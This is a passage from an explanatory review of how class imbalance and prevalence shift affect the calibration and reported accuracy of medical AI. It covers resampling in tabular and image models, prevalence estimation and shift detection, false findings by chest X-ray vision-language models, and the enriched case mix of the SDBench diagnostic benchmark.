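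The direction of the error depends on which class is rare. In a sepsis dataset where 92.6% of patients survived, balancing made a model that predicted survival underestimate it, with an intercept of about 2.53, the same value the formula gives. Where normal cases are the minority, as in the Pap smear study, balancing should make a model less likely to call a case abnormal.

### Whether the damage can be repaired

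Researchers disagree about how fully recalibration can undo the effects of balancing. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, re-estimating the intercept on the original data brought it back to almost zero. But oversampling and SMOTE had also made high predicted risks too high and low ones too low, which a single shift cannot correct. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derived a correction for models trained on balanced data. The corrected models had the same AUROC as the uncorrected ones and were generally better calibrated.

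Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested six algorithms in 18 simulated scenarios. Balancing generally made the models overestimate risk, and correcting the intercept did not always restore good calibration. With 2% prevalence, however, every balancing method improved the AUROC of support vector machines and random forests, and undersampling sometimes improved their calibration too, after the intercept was reset. Andersen's team also found one gain, in a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered the area under its precision-recall curve from 0.22 to 0.19.

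The Goorbergh, Piccininni and Carriero papers share two authors, Ben Van Calster and Maarten van Smeden. The papers are therefore not fully independent, which makes Andersen's results more important.

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that giving rare conditions more weight in training reduced calibration error for the under-represented class but did not consistently improve overall calibration error. The first result seems to contradict the evidence above, but results for one class can mislead. Among patients who all have the disease, the observed frequency is 100%, so any change that raises their scores looks like an improvement. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues made this objection to an older study that said undersampling improved probabilities for the rare class.

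None of the 71 empirical studies reviewed in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration, which helps explain why the problem can go unnoticed. In the paper's own benchmark, SMOTE beat training without resampling in 83.5% of comparisons on a measure that rewards a balance between sensitivity and specificity, but in only 49.7% on AUROC. One would expect this if SMOTE mainly moves the operating point. Class weights did no better than SMOTE when the underlying model was strong, and a tuned threshold beat SMOTE even on the balance measure.

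### Why developers of image classifiers still balance

Intharah and colleagues' advice against resampling applies only to tabular data. An image network has to learn which features to look for as well as how to weigh them, and it may learn little about a disease that rarely appears in its training data. Networks train on small batches of images and update after each batch. With 1% prevalence and 32 images per batch, 72% of batches contain no disease, and a single diseased image in one of the others can have a large effect on that update.

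*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) uses handwritten digits to demonstrate the problem. The training set had 100 images of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. The network first learned to recognise the common digits, then to tell the rare ones from the common ones, and only later to tell the rare ones apart. Class weights helped early in training. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation for why this kind of training fits the majority first. Ismail's *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) argues that training longer does not solve the problem, because the network eventually memorises its few rare examples without learning anything that works on new ones.

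*Integrating augmentation-aware manifold smoothing and momentum-adjusted loss for handling class imbalance* reports that some diseases appear in fewer than 1% of the images in one large public collection of chest X-rays, and that standard models tend to miss them.

Moving the threshold after training can fix a network that ranks the images well but gives the rare disease low scores. It can't help if the network never learned to recognise the disease, because then no threshold separates the sick from the healthy. The AUROC distinguishes these cases, so it is the figure to compare when deciding whether to balance the training data.

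Direct evidence from images is mixed. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) describes a network that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Its overall accuracy was 89.19% with class weights and 89.25% without. But overall accuracy depends mostly on the common syndromes, so class weights could have changed accuracy on the rarest ones without changing the overall figure much.

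One compromise is to balance only part of the training. Intharah and colleagues describe work from 2020 in which researchers trained a network to learn visual features from the natural mix of images, then retrained only its last stage on balanced samples. This worked better than balancing from the start. The final scores still reflect balanced data, so they need the prevalence correction too. A 2021 study cited in the same review found that networks trained on very uneven classes were more overconfident than those trained on balanced ones, so leaving the data unbalanced doesn't guarantee good calibration either.

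### Overcalling that the formula does not remove

The formula corrects a base rate that is too high, but it doesn't correct the likelihood ratios, which are also wrong if the training data included too few harmless cases. The skin cancer software trained only on biopsied lesions has this problem.

In this invented example, a pale patch appears in 60% of cancers but only 0.5% of the healthy training images, which came from people with no other bowel problems. The likelihood ratio is therefore 120, and a model trained on balanced data scores an image with a patch at 99%. Correcting for a prevalence of 1% lowers the score to 55%. But in the clinic, one healthy patient in ten has an old scar, and half of these scars look like the patch. The patch therefore appears in about 5.5% of healthy patients, which reduces the likelihood ratio to 11 and the probability of cancer to 10%. Correcting for prevalence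 removes much of the error, but the score is still more than five times too high.

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls a change in how a class looks "conditional shift" and a change only in the proportions of the classes "label shift". A hospital can tell them apart by running the model on a few hundred of its own patients who are known to be healthy. If only prevalence has changed, the share of these patients above any raw score will match the developers' test results. In the example, that share would rise from 0.5% to 5.5%. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms, but the model would then miss cancers that look like scars. The model needs training on scars to distinguish them from cancers.

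How developers balance their data affects this risk. Undersampling the RARE25 training set to equal class sizes would discard about 95% of its normal images. A harmless variant that appeared in 29 of them would then appear in only one or two. Oversampling or class weights would keep all 29. Healthy tissue varies widely, as Jaspers and colleagues point out, so the discarded images are valuable for their variety as well as their number.

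The problem is more extreme in factories. According to *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026), manufacturers often store only pictures of faulty products, so every training image contains a defect. The paper warns that this can push a model towards false positives, but does not measure the effect. The resampling studies don't measure it for medicine either, because they test on patients drawn from the same source as the training data. Researchers therefore still know little about how much overcalling comes from unfamiliar normal images and how much comes from the base rate.

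### Estimating prevalence without labels

To use the formula, a hospital needs the effective prevalence in training, after accounting for any resampling or weighting, and the prevalence among its own patients. It also needs a model that was well calibrated at the training prevalence. The result is still usable if the prevalence estimate is moderately wrong. For the raw score of 0.90, assuming a prevalence of 2% instead of 1% gives a probability of 16% instead of 8%.

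The hospital's prevalence may be unknown, because nobody has checked the new patients against a reference standard. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes two main ways to estimate it from the model's output. One uses the sensitivity and specificity that the developers measured. The share of patients the model flags is a mixture of true and false positives, so:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

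Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 10.8% of new patients. The estimated prevalence is (0.108 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 1%.

The other method, expectation-maximisation, uses the full scores. It starts with a guess at the prevalence, corrects every patient's score with the formula, and takes the average corrected score as the next guess. It repeats the last two steps until the estimate stops changing.

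Godau and colleagues report that such estimates were accurate and reliable across their 30 tasks, and use them to adjust classifiers without new labels. The estimates are harder to make for rare diseases, because most of the cases the model flags are false positives. In the example, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.2% to 1.8% with 10,000 patients. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen patients against the reference standard would give a range of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

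A larger danger is that the model mistakes unfamiliar normal images for disease. If specificity at the new hospital is 88% instead of 90%, the model flags 12.8% of patients, and the estimated prevalence is 3.5% when the true prevalence is 1%. The correction then leaves the scores too high because the model is already flagging too many patients.

Poor calibration causes errors as well. In simulations for *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), which does not concern medical images, estimates got worse as the model's probabilities became less accurate, but they remained much closer to the truth than uncorrected ones. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) found that the estimation methods did not reveal that one group of patients had been labelled under a system that lacked one of the cancer subtypes,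 so researchers had to learn this from the documentation.

### Detecting a shift after deployment

Prevalence can also change after a hospital installs a model, for instance when the hospital starts to receive patients from a screening programme. A rise in high scores might mean more disease, but a new scanner can also cause it. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that correcting for prevalence when the scanner is the real cause can make calibration much worse.

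Their method uses two statistical tests to compare recent images with a reference set from the model's validation. One test compares the model's scores, which respond to prevalence, and the other compares general image features extracted by a separate network trained without disease labels. If either test finds a difference, the method estimates the new prevalence and resamples the reference set to match it. If the image features then agree, the change in prevalence caused the difference. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and a further comparison of the scores shows whether prevalence has changed too.

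The team tested this method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. On average, it correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. On mammograms, with 250 new examinations, monitoring the scores alone detected only 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, compared with at least 80% for nearly all the feature-based tests.

When both prevalence and the images had changed, the method correctly identified the combination 85% of the time with 1,000 images, but only about 75% of the time in one of the chest X-ray collections. It raised a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons where nothing had changed, which would mean two or three false alarms a year for a hospital that checked a new batch every week. The researchers created the shifts by resampling existing collections, and the mammography task was grading breast density rather than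 finding cancer. The results therefore don't show how well the method would detect a change in cancer prevalence from, for example, 0.5% to 1% in a screening programme, where 1,000 images would contain only five or ten cancers.

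## Chest X-ray models that report disease on normal films

An image classifier outputs a number for each disease, whereas a vision-language model, which joins an image-reading network to a language model, writes text. It can describe a chest X-ray, answer a question about it or draft a whole report. If the model has learned to report too much disease, a hospital can't simply apply the prevalence correction to its output, because a sentence such as "there is a small pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) has no log-odds to shift.

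### Six models and 153 normal films

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. Software had already labeled the films with the abnormalities mentioned in the radiologists' reports. By those labels, 153 films were normal and the other 703 (82%) had at least one abnormality.

Each model received three requests about each film: describe all visible findings, answer yes or no to whether a named finding was present, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the image). A keyword search then looked for 12 kinds of abnormality in the answers, skipping any described as absent. Normal films have none of the 12, so any that the search found in answers about those films were invented.

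| Model | Answers with a false finding, normal films | Lowest possible rate without the differential diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 7.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.4% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 31% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.3% | 54% |
| InternVL2 | 70.8% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 84% |

Asking for a differential diagnosis of a normal film encourages a model to speculate. The last column therefore gives the lowest possible rate of false findings for the other two requests, calculated as if every differential diagnosis contained one. Gemini 3 Flash still reported nonexistent disease in at least 84% of its answers to those two requests.

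BiomedCLIP compares the image with a fixed list of findings and reports those that match closely enough, rather than writing text. It rarely reported false findings on normal films, but it made errors on 81% of the films with a single abnormality, and most of its errors overall were omissions. A strict cut-off may therefore explain much of its low rate of false findings.

Developers have released newer models since this test, so the table does not describe the current ones.

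### A benchmark made mostly of disease

HalluCXR is itself an enriched dataset. The correct answer was yes for 79% of its yes/no questions, so a program that always said yes would be wrong only 21% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, gives that program 50%, the same as guessing. For five of the models, Wang and Li report both measures or the figures needed to calculate them:

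| Model | Wrong answers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.8% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 20.9% | 50.0% |
| Always saying yes | 21% | 50% |
| BiomedCLIP | 27.6% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.0% | 54.8% |

The two models with the fewest wrong answers did no better than a program that always answers yes. Qwen2-VL looks far worse than the rest because it mostly answered no. Its sensitivity was 20.8% and its specificity was 88.8%. At those rates, if 79% of the correct answers had been no, it would have been wrong about a quarter of the time, while the always-yes program would have been wrong 79% of the time.

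The choice of questions created another problem. About 180 of the 856 questions had the answer no, and the 153 normal films must account for most of them, which leaves only about 27 that could have been about an absent finding on an abnormal film. A model that answered yes whenever a film looked abnormal would have scored about 97% without identifying any disease.

Wang and Li recommend yes/no questions as an easy first safeguard because the models made far fewer errors answering them than describing a film freely. Gemini 3 Flash's error rate fell from 95.7% to 20.8%. But the model mostly answered yes, which was usually correct in this test, so much of that improvement would disappear on normal films.

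The keyword search agreed well with a check by hand. Wang and Li's second measure, which used Gemini as an automated judge to find subtler errors and grade their severity, is harder to interpret. They compared 210 of Gemini's verdicts with their own, having found errors in 172 answers and none in 38. Gemini flagged 171 of the 172, but it also flagged 34 of the 38 clean answers. Its F1 score was 0.907, and flagging every answer would have scored 0.901. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.150, which Wang and Li call a base-rate artefact. A shortage of clean answers does lower kappa, but specificity does not depend on the base rate, and Gemini's was only 11% (4 of 38). With so few clean answers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 4% to 24%, but even 24% would be poor.

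The paper's claim that normal films have the most severe errors relies heavily on this judge. Severe errors made up 51.9% of the errors on normal films and between 27.4% and 43.8% on the others. Part of the difference comes from the grading criteria, which list an invented pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on a normal film as an example of the most severe grade. Abnormal films also give models more opportunities to make less severe errors, such as overstating the severity of a real finding. When severe errors are counted per answer instead of per error, only Gemini 3 Flash made them most often on normal films.

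### Answering without the X-ray

A model can do well on an enriched test without using the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes/no questions. Two were language models that received only the question text. One of them, MedGemma-27B-text, answered yes to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present.

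| | 452 questions, finding always present | 1,400 questions, 46% yes | All 2,548 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B-text, no image | 91.8% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Always yes | 100% | 46.4% | 48.0% |
| Always no | 0% | 53.6% | 52.0% |

The remaining 696 questions asked whether a sentence from a report described the film correctly.

On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, MedGemma-27B-text beat every vision-language model that used the image. It scored 4.5 percentage points higher than Gemma-4-26B, the best of those models on the full set. But on the questions that required the image, Gemma-4-26B's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than MedGemma-27B-text's. A test set in which every case is abnormal measures only sensitivity, so it gives the highest score to the model that answers yes most often.

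The researchers tested which systems used the image by keeping the question the same and swapping the film for another patient's. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes for every film. Three vision-language models responded to the change of film, but when the new film reversed the correct answer, they still repeated about half of the answers they had gotten right on the original. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

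When the researchers replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models that used images said no every time they answered a question about a finding. Their default answer was therefore no, the opposite of MedGemma-27B-text's. If these models report findings that are absent from real films, something in the films must be causing the error.

*RadMatch* (2026) compared report-writing models with a fixed template that describes a healthy chest, the written equivalent of always saying no. A model beats the template only if its reports contain more correct significant findings than unsupported ones. MIMIC-CXR comes from a hospital where many patients were very ill, and its reports average 2.9 significant findings. Even on this dataset, only three chest X-ray models beat the template.

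### Opposite tendencies on the same films

Not all models overcall. Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, tested three commercial models in March and April 2026, including a later GPT model than the one in HalluCXR. For each of three conditions they used 1,500 films from Stanford's CheXpert collection, half of them showing the condition. All the models received the same films and the same instructions. These are the results for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion:

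| Model | Oedema: sensitivity | Oedema: specificity | Effusion: sensitivity | Effusion: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3% | over 97% | 42.4% | over 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.6% | 46.1% | 39.6% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 24.1% | 67.3% | 80.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro reported oedema on three-quarters of the films without it, and GPT-5.4 missed it on nearly all the films that showed it. Claude Opus 4.5 overreported oedema but missed most effusions, so a model's bias can differ by disease. Despite missing so much oedema, GPT-5.4 had the highest AUROC for every condition, between 0.836 and 0.883, which means it ranked the films well but its threshold for reporting a condition as present was much too high.

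These films were probably easier to classify than typical hospital films because the researchers excluded any that showed either of the other two conditions. The oedema test, for example, included no patients with an enlarged heart and clear lungs. Specificity in ordinary patients could be even lower.

Other tests have also found some models that over-report disease and others that miss it. *A comparative accuracy study of multimodal LLMs, VLM and agent-based framework* found that general-purpose models had high specificity but low sensitivity for lung nodules. Some language models that read written cases also lean towards calling patients healthy. In contrast, ChatGPT-5 had a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 12.5% on dental X-rays, according to *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*.

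The same model can over-report disease at one hospital and miss it at another. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) tested two medical models, CheXagent and MedGemma, on three collections. CheXagent had a higher false-positive rate on MIMIC-CXR than on the American collection OpenI for all six findings, with a gap of 56 percentage points for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). On PadChest, a Spanish collection, CheXagent missed every positive case for five of the six findings, and MedGemma reported no findings as present in 21,862 judgements. A result this extreme could come from how the image files were prepared, but it shows that a tendency measured at one hospital may not hold at another.

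### How training reports could teach overcalling

Wang and Li suggest that the false findings on normal films arise because training data contain too many abnormal reports. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible for models trained on hospital collections. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, note that MIMIC-CXR over-represents critically ill patients in intensive care. These patients' films also show breathing tubes and drains, which a model may learn to associate with disease.

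The explanation is harder to check for the models in HalluCXR. Google and OpenAI disclose little about the training data for Gemini and GPT, and three of the other four models are also general-purpose. The exception, BiomedCLIP, invented the fewest findings, even though it was trained on images and captions from scientific papers, which presumably show disease more often than a clinic's images do.

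Training reports may also mislead a model because radiologists describe abnormalities in detail but often don't mention the parts of a film that look normal. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (2023) counted about one negative mention of a condition for every three positive ones in MIMIC-CXR's training reports.

This could produce overcalling. Suppose 50 of 1,000 films show a pleural effusion. The reports mention all 50, but they note the absence of an effusion on only 200 of the other 950 films. Of the 250 reports that discuss effusions, 20% describe one, although the true prevalence is 5%. A model trained on these reports would discuss effusions on about a quarter of films and could still report the right number of them. But if a user asks it to comment on effusions in every film, it may report them as though 20% of films had one. Omitting normal findings from reports has the same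 effect as leaving negatives unchecked in verification bias.

In *SemEnrich*, Gulluk and Gevaert (2026) tried putting the missing statements back. They grouped similar sentences from a large collection of chest X-ray reports and had a language model label each group as normal or abnormal. They added a normal sentence to a report if at least a few other reports contained that sentence along with everything already in the report. A report of a mass near the right lung might gain a sentence saying that the ribs looked intact. They trained five language models on the original reports and on the enriched ones, and tested them on unaltered reports.

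The average RadGraph-F1, which measures agreement with the radiologist's findings and how they relate to each other, rose from 25.7% to 27.6%. CheXbert-F1, which measures whether reports name the right conditions across 14 categories, rose from 36.0% to 36.9%, but it fell for one of the five models, and the differences were mostly smaller than the variation between training runs. On 20,000 MIMIC-CXR reports, CheXbert-F1 rose from 52.7% to 55.8%. Adding the same number of random sentences instead lowered the scores, so longer reports alone did not produce the gain.

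This experiment supports the idea that omitting normal statements harms report-writing models. It is weaker evidence that the omissions cause overcalling, because a model can also raise its F1 score by missing fewer findings. The experiment also changed the sentences in each report without changing the share of normal films.

Chest CT reports in two collections contain about twice as many negative statements as positive ones. According to *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned* (2026), reports average 14.8 negative statements and 6.0 positive ones in one large collection, and 10.4 and 4.7 in another, CTRG-Chest. If missing negatives were the main cause of false findings, one might expect CT models to do better against an all-normal template. *RadMatch* found that most CT models did not beat the template, and none did on CTRG-Chest. However, CT scans are harder to interpret, and the models may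 have learned from other collections, so this result does not rule out missing negatives as the main cause.

The pattern of errors in HalluCXR also fits the idea that models learn which findings are common. The models most often invented lung opacity, pleural effusion and an enlarged heart, which are all common. They most often missed rarer findings, including 75% of fractures and 71% of pneumothoraces. Bayes' rule predicts something similar for a model that gets little information from the film, because its answers will depend mostly on base rates. But this would happen even if the training data matched the true prevalence of each disease, so the pattern does not show that the data were enriched.

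Common phrases can also lead a model to wrongly rule out disease. *RadJEPA* (2026) reports that its model sometimes wrote that there was no pleural effusion and no pneumothorax when one of them was clearly present. Reports often rule out both in one sentence, which the model may have learned to repeat. *Semantically Informed Salient Regions Guided Radiology Report Generation* (Hou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) attributes inaccurate reports to an imbalance within the images, because abnormalities are usually subtle and cover little of the film. Even a dataset with too many abnormal cases can therefore contain mostly healthy tissue.

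### Prompts, long answers and noisy labels

The wording of a prompt can change how readily a model reports findings, without retraining. In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, which tested whether models could find tubes and other devices on chest films, different prompts changed sensitivity by a factor of two or three. HalluCXR's request to "describe all findings visible" may imply that the film has findings.

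Longer answers also give a model more chances to be wrong. If it comments on 12 conditions and has a 5% chance of inventing each one, 46% of its answers will contain at least one false finding. In HalluCXR, answers with errors averaged 1,297 characters, while error-free answers averaged 402. Much of this difference comes from the type of question, since yes/no answers were short and had fewer errors. Within each type, length predicted errors fairly well for differential diagnoses (AUROC 0.789), less well for free descriptions (0.645), and not at all for yes/no answers (0.449).

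Developers sometimes deliberately encourage long answers. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA model that explains its reading step by step. The team chose the more descriptive MIMIC-CXR reports and had a language model expand each to one or two pages, which they acknowledge could add mild speculation. Later in training, they penalised answers shorter than 400 tokens (word fragments) because the model had begun to skip its checks of normal anatomy. Choosing longer reports may also have removed many normal films, whose reports tend to be short. The study does not separate these effects.

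Case mix also affected the time savings this team measured. Two radiologists read ten films, eight of them abnormal. With the model's help, their average reading time fell from about 5.5 minutes to 2.5 for abnormal films but stayed about the same for normal ones. The average saving was therefore about 2.4 minutes per film, but it would be about 0.6 minutes in a clinic where 20% of films are abnormal.

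Label errors make all of these rates less certain. In an example from Rafferty and Rajan, labelling software recorded the phrase "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" as pneumonia. A model trained on many such labels will learn to report disease on clear lungs. Labels that miss real disease also make a correct model seem to invent it, as in Chavoshi and colleagues' simulation. The radiologist's report can cause the same problem, since radiologists may leave out visible findings that they consider irrelevant to the patient, as *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) points out. Some of the false findings in HalluCXR may therefore be real, but label errors are unlikely to account for rates as high as 89%, particularly when another model's rate on the same films was 7.6%.

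### Changing only the share of normal films

To test the training-data explanation directly, researchers could train the same model several times on the same number of films from one hospital, varying the share of normal films (for example, 20%, 50% and 80%). They would then run each version on the same test films. If training on too many abnormal films causes overcalling, false findings should fall as the share of normal films rises. The researchers would also need to count missed findings, because a model that became less likely to report any finding would produce fewer false findings but miss more real ones. The experiments with balanced patient data ran a similar test on models that output a probability.

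Neither *HalluCXR* nor *SemEnrich* ran such a test on models that write text. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (2025) comes closer, testing a model that matches X-rays to existing reports. Given a normal film, the model had to find the one normal report among 2,999 abnormal ones. After training on MIMIC-CXR alone, it ranked the normal report 68th. After further training that included a private hospital's data, with more than half of the reports normal, it picked the normal report 99.7% of the time.

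This is a large improvement, but the second version also had more data, from a different hospital, and either difference could have helped it regardless of the share of normal films. Choosing the best match from a list is also easier than writing a report, where a model can add a false finding to an otherwise correct description. The result suggests that seeing more normal films helps a model recognise one, but it doesn't show how much the case mix contributes to overcalling in written reports.

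### Reducing false findings after training

Even without knowing the cause, a hospital can make a model report less. One way is to ask several models and accept a finding only if enough of them mention it. The number of votes then works as a score with an adjustable threshold. Wang and Li tried this with their six models:

| Votes required | Absent findings reported | Present findings missed | PPV |
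|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 12.4% | 29% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 30.0% | 42% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 53.0% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 72.7% | 85% |

Requiring three votes removed most of the false findings but missed more than half of the real ones. Giving more weight to the models whose stated confidence was more accurate was a better compromise. It reported 9.9% of the findings that were absent and missed 35.8% of those that were present.

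The PPVs would be lower where findings are rarer. On average, each finding was present on about 13% of these films. If it were present on 2%, the PPV with three votes would be 15%.

Another way to get a score is to ask the model how confident it is. Haupt and colleagues calculated their AUROCs from such answers. GPT-5.4's results suggest that a hospital could detect far more disease by lowering the confidence required to call a film positive. With enough films of known diagnosis, it could also convert the stated confidence into probabilities and correct those for prevalence. Both steps work only if the stated confidence varies with the evidence. In HalluCXR, Qwen2-VL gave 100% confidence for 89% of its answers, and about three-quarters of those contained errors, so no threshold could separate most of its right answers from its wrong ones.

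## Language models tested on published diagnostic puzzles

Most of the films in Wang and Li's chest X-ray test showed disease, but the 153 normal ones still showed how often each model reported a finding that wasn't there. The best-known test of language models on written cases has no such comparison group, because every patient in it has a disease. Microsoft built it from cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they were hard to diagnose and doctors can learn from them.

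### Turning a case report into an encounter

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced SDBench (Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark), built from 304 consecutive cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The diagnoses ranged from Covid-19 pneumonia to a hormone-producing tumour that lowered a newborn's blood sugar. Earlier benchmarks had given models the whole case at once, including the results of the tests the hospital's doctors had ordered. In SDBench, a model sees only two or three sentences at first, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and low blood oxygen. It can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

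A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and answers each request. It gives a test result only if the player orders that test by name, and it does not interpret results. At first it replied "Not Available" when the published case lacked a result, but the player could infer from this that the test would not lead to the diagnosis. The researchers therefore had it invent a plausible result that fitted the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, none of which gave the diagnosis away.

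A third model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses. They disagreed with the judge on five and thought it was too strict on four of those.

The researchers also estimated the cost of each diagnosis. Each round of questions counted as a $300 doctor's visit, and software matched each test to a price list from a large American health system. Without these costs, a model could order any number of tests without penalty.

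Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests that would add little, and one checks the others' work for mistakes.

### Four times as accurate as the doctors

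For comparison, 21 American and British physicians used the same gatekeeper through a chat window. They had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
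| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. With no budget limit, the panel raised o3's score by about three percentage points, which could be due to chance, but it cut the cost by 40%. The panel helped weaker models more.

The test conditions lowered the physicians' scores. They could not look anything up, because the cases are online and a search might have found the answer. They also had to diagnose diseases that a family doctor would normally refer to a specialist. However, they saw only the 56 most recent cases. The AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full 304, so the table slightly understates the gap on those 56 cases.

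The 56 recent cases also served as a hidden test set. The researchers did not run MAI-DxO on them until they had finished designing it, and the journal had published most of them after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the older cases, which is good evidence that the models had not simply memorised the answers. But the hidden cases came from the same journal, whose editors choose cases in the same way. If the researchers had tuned the panel's instructions to suit rare and serious diseases, testing it on more cases of that kind would not have revealed this.

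### What a test without healthy patients rewards

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the patients in SDBench was healthy or had a benign condition, and that they therefore could not measure false positives. SDBench does include hard cases of disease, unlike the early studies of the CEA blood test, which lacked hard-to-detect cancers.

A system isn't penalized on these puzzles for always naming a disease, as with the chest X-ray questions where the finding was always present. In an invented example, a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a serious disease. One system names a serious disease for every patient, and another does so only when the evidence is strong.

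| | Score on puzzles | Correct in the clinic | Patients wrongly told they have a serious disease, among the 900 who don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names a disease | 80% | 80 of 1,000 | 900 |
| Names one on strong evidence | 70% | 880 of 1,000 | 90 |

The first system scores higher on the puzzles but would be unusable in the clinic. Nobody knows whether MAI-DxO is like the first system or the second, because a test that includes only sick patients can't distinguish them.

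The choice of cases can also reward a system for favoring rare diseases. Suppose a rare disease and a common one cause similar symptoms, and a particular set of findings is five times as frequent in patients with the rare disease. If a clinic sees 100 patients with the common disease for each one with the rare disease, the odds that a patient with these findings has the rare disease are 5 to 100. A journal might publish as many cases of one as of the other, since the rare disease is more instructive, and the odds among its cases would then be 5 to 1. A system that names the rare disease whenever a case has these findings would be right about 83% of the time on the journal's puzzles but only about 5% of the time in the clinic.

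This is the same prevalence shift that affects image classifiers, but here it affects a choice between two diseases. In principle, it can be corrected if the system has information about where its patients come from. Nori and colleagues prompted the unaided models to order tests and question the patient until they could reach a diagnosis, but the prompt didn't include the source of the cases. The models had to infer from each case whether it came from a family practice or a journal's diagnostic puzzles.

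The gap also affects the cost figures, because every patient in the table had something to find. With a healthy patient, a system may keep ordering tests because it stops only when it is confident enough of a disease, or it may stop after a few normal results. The average of $2,396 does not show which would happen.

Extra tests can also cause false alarms, a harm that SDBench probably understates. The physicians ordered an average of 7.2 tests per case. If each test is falsely abnormal in 5% of healthy people and the errors are independent, a healthy patient who has seven tests has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. In a hospital, a false alarm can lead to further scans or a biopsy. In SDBench, the gatekeeper has access to the true diagnosis and generates missing results to fit the case, so an unnecessary test is less likely to produce a misleading abnormality.

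### The 2026 version and its emergency patients

*Science* published a larger version of the study in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the journal cases in it as highly unusual and confusing. The new study gave some physicians access to reference materials and added a second set of patients from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

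| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

Access to textbooks and the internet raised the physicians' score on the journal cases by 14 points. MAI-DxO was then 2.3 times as accurate as the physicians, down from nearly four times. On the emergency cases, it was 1.7 times as accurate. The physicians were still generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would normally send patients like those in the journal to specialists or a team.

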